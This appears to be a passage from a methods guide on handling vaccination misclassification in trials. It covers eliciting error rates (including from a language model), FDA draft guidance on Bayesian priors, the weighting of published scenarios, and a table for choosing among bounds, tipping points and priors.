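### Asking a language model

Much of what makes site staff worth asking about a clinic's error rate is unwritten, such as the two months when the registry link was down. A team with no staff left to ask could get a range from a language model in seconds, but the model is unlikely to have this knowledge. It could reasonably help to list the places where patients might have been vaccinated, or to draft the question sheet.

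Practice questions are also a weaker test for a model than for a nurse. The Ontario study may be in the model's training data, so a correct answer of 23 would not show that the model can estimate an unpublished rate. A fairer test would compare the model's ranges with counts from clinics whose records the team has checked but not published. Without such a test, a model's range can serve at most as one more scenario.

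### What the US regulator asks of a prior

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) covers Bayesian analyses that support the main conclusion of a drug trial. It is not binding and would not cover a trial of staff training. Its examples mostly take prior information from earlier trials or related groups of patients. For instance, the main analysis of a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, formally included data from an earlier trial. A prior based on staff opinion has no such data behind it, so a sponsor would have more to justify.

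Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft as asking for explicit success criteria, carefully justified priors, advance evaluation of the design's performance, and computations that reviewers can follow. For an elicited error rate, the team would fix the prior before seeing the outcomes, then simulate trials in which the staff are wrong and report how often the analysis finds a benefit that does not exist.

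### The case for stating a prior anyway

Results from scenarios and bounds still depend on opinion, because readers have to decide which values are plausible. In the veterans' trial, those who hoped the training would work can focus on the odds ratio of 1.209, and sceptics on 0.875. With a prior, others can at least see and criticise the analyst's weights.

Readers can also replace those weights if the team publishes its scenarios. In the veterans' trial, the model did not use the data to update the error rates, so the probability of a benefit under any mixture of scenarios is the weighted average of the published probabilities. Equal weights on all nine scenarios give 51%. A reader who is sure that undocumented patients in the training arm were more often vaccinated, and weights those three scenarios equally, gets 72%, while a reader who is sure of the opposite gets 30%.

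*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* gives sensitivity a trapezoidal prior from 75% to 95%, flat between 80% and 90%. It also calculates how many people in the comparison group would need to have had undocumented stress for the data to be compatible with true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. Readers who reject the prior can still use these thresholds.

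### Choosing a method

A team can calculate bounds and tipping points in a spreadsheet from the published counts alone, so these should come first. If the conclusion holds under the worst misclassification that anyone considers possible, the team doesn't need to elicit anything.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The team can still reach patients or open charts | A validation sample, concentrated on the patients whose status is in doubt |
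| Only some sites can check records | Counts from those sites, with an elicited judgement of how different the other sites are |
| Counts set firm limits but nobody knows where the rate lies between them | Bounds, narrowed by any limit on the gap between groups that staff will defend |
| Staff have relevant knowledge and the result depends on the error rates | An elicited prior, with the scenarios and the tipping point beside it |
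| Nobody has relevant knowledge | A tipping point, without a prior |
| The outcome is neither rare nor nearly universal, and a measured characteristic predicts it strongly | Error rates estimated from patients' characteristics, as a check on another method |
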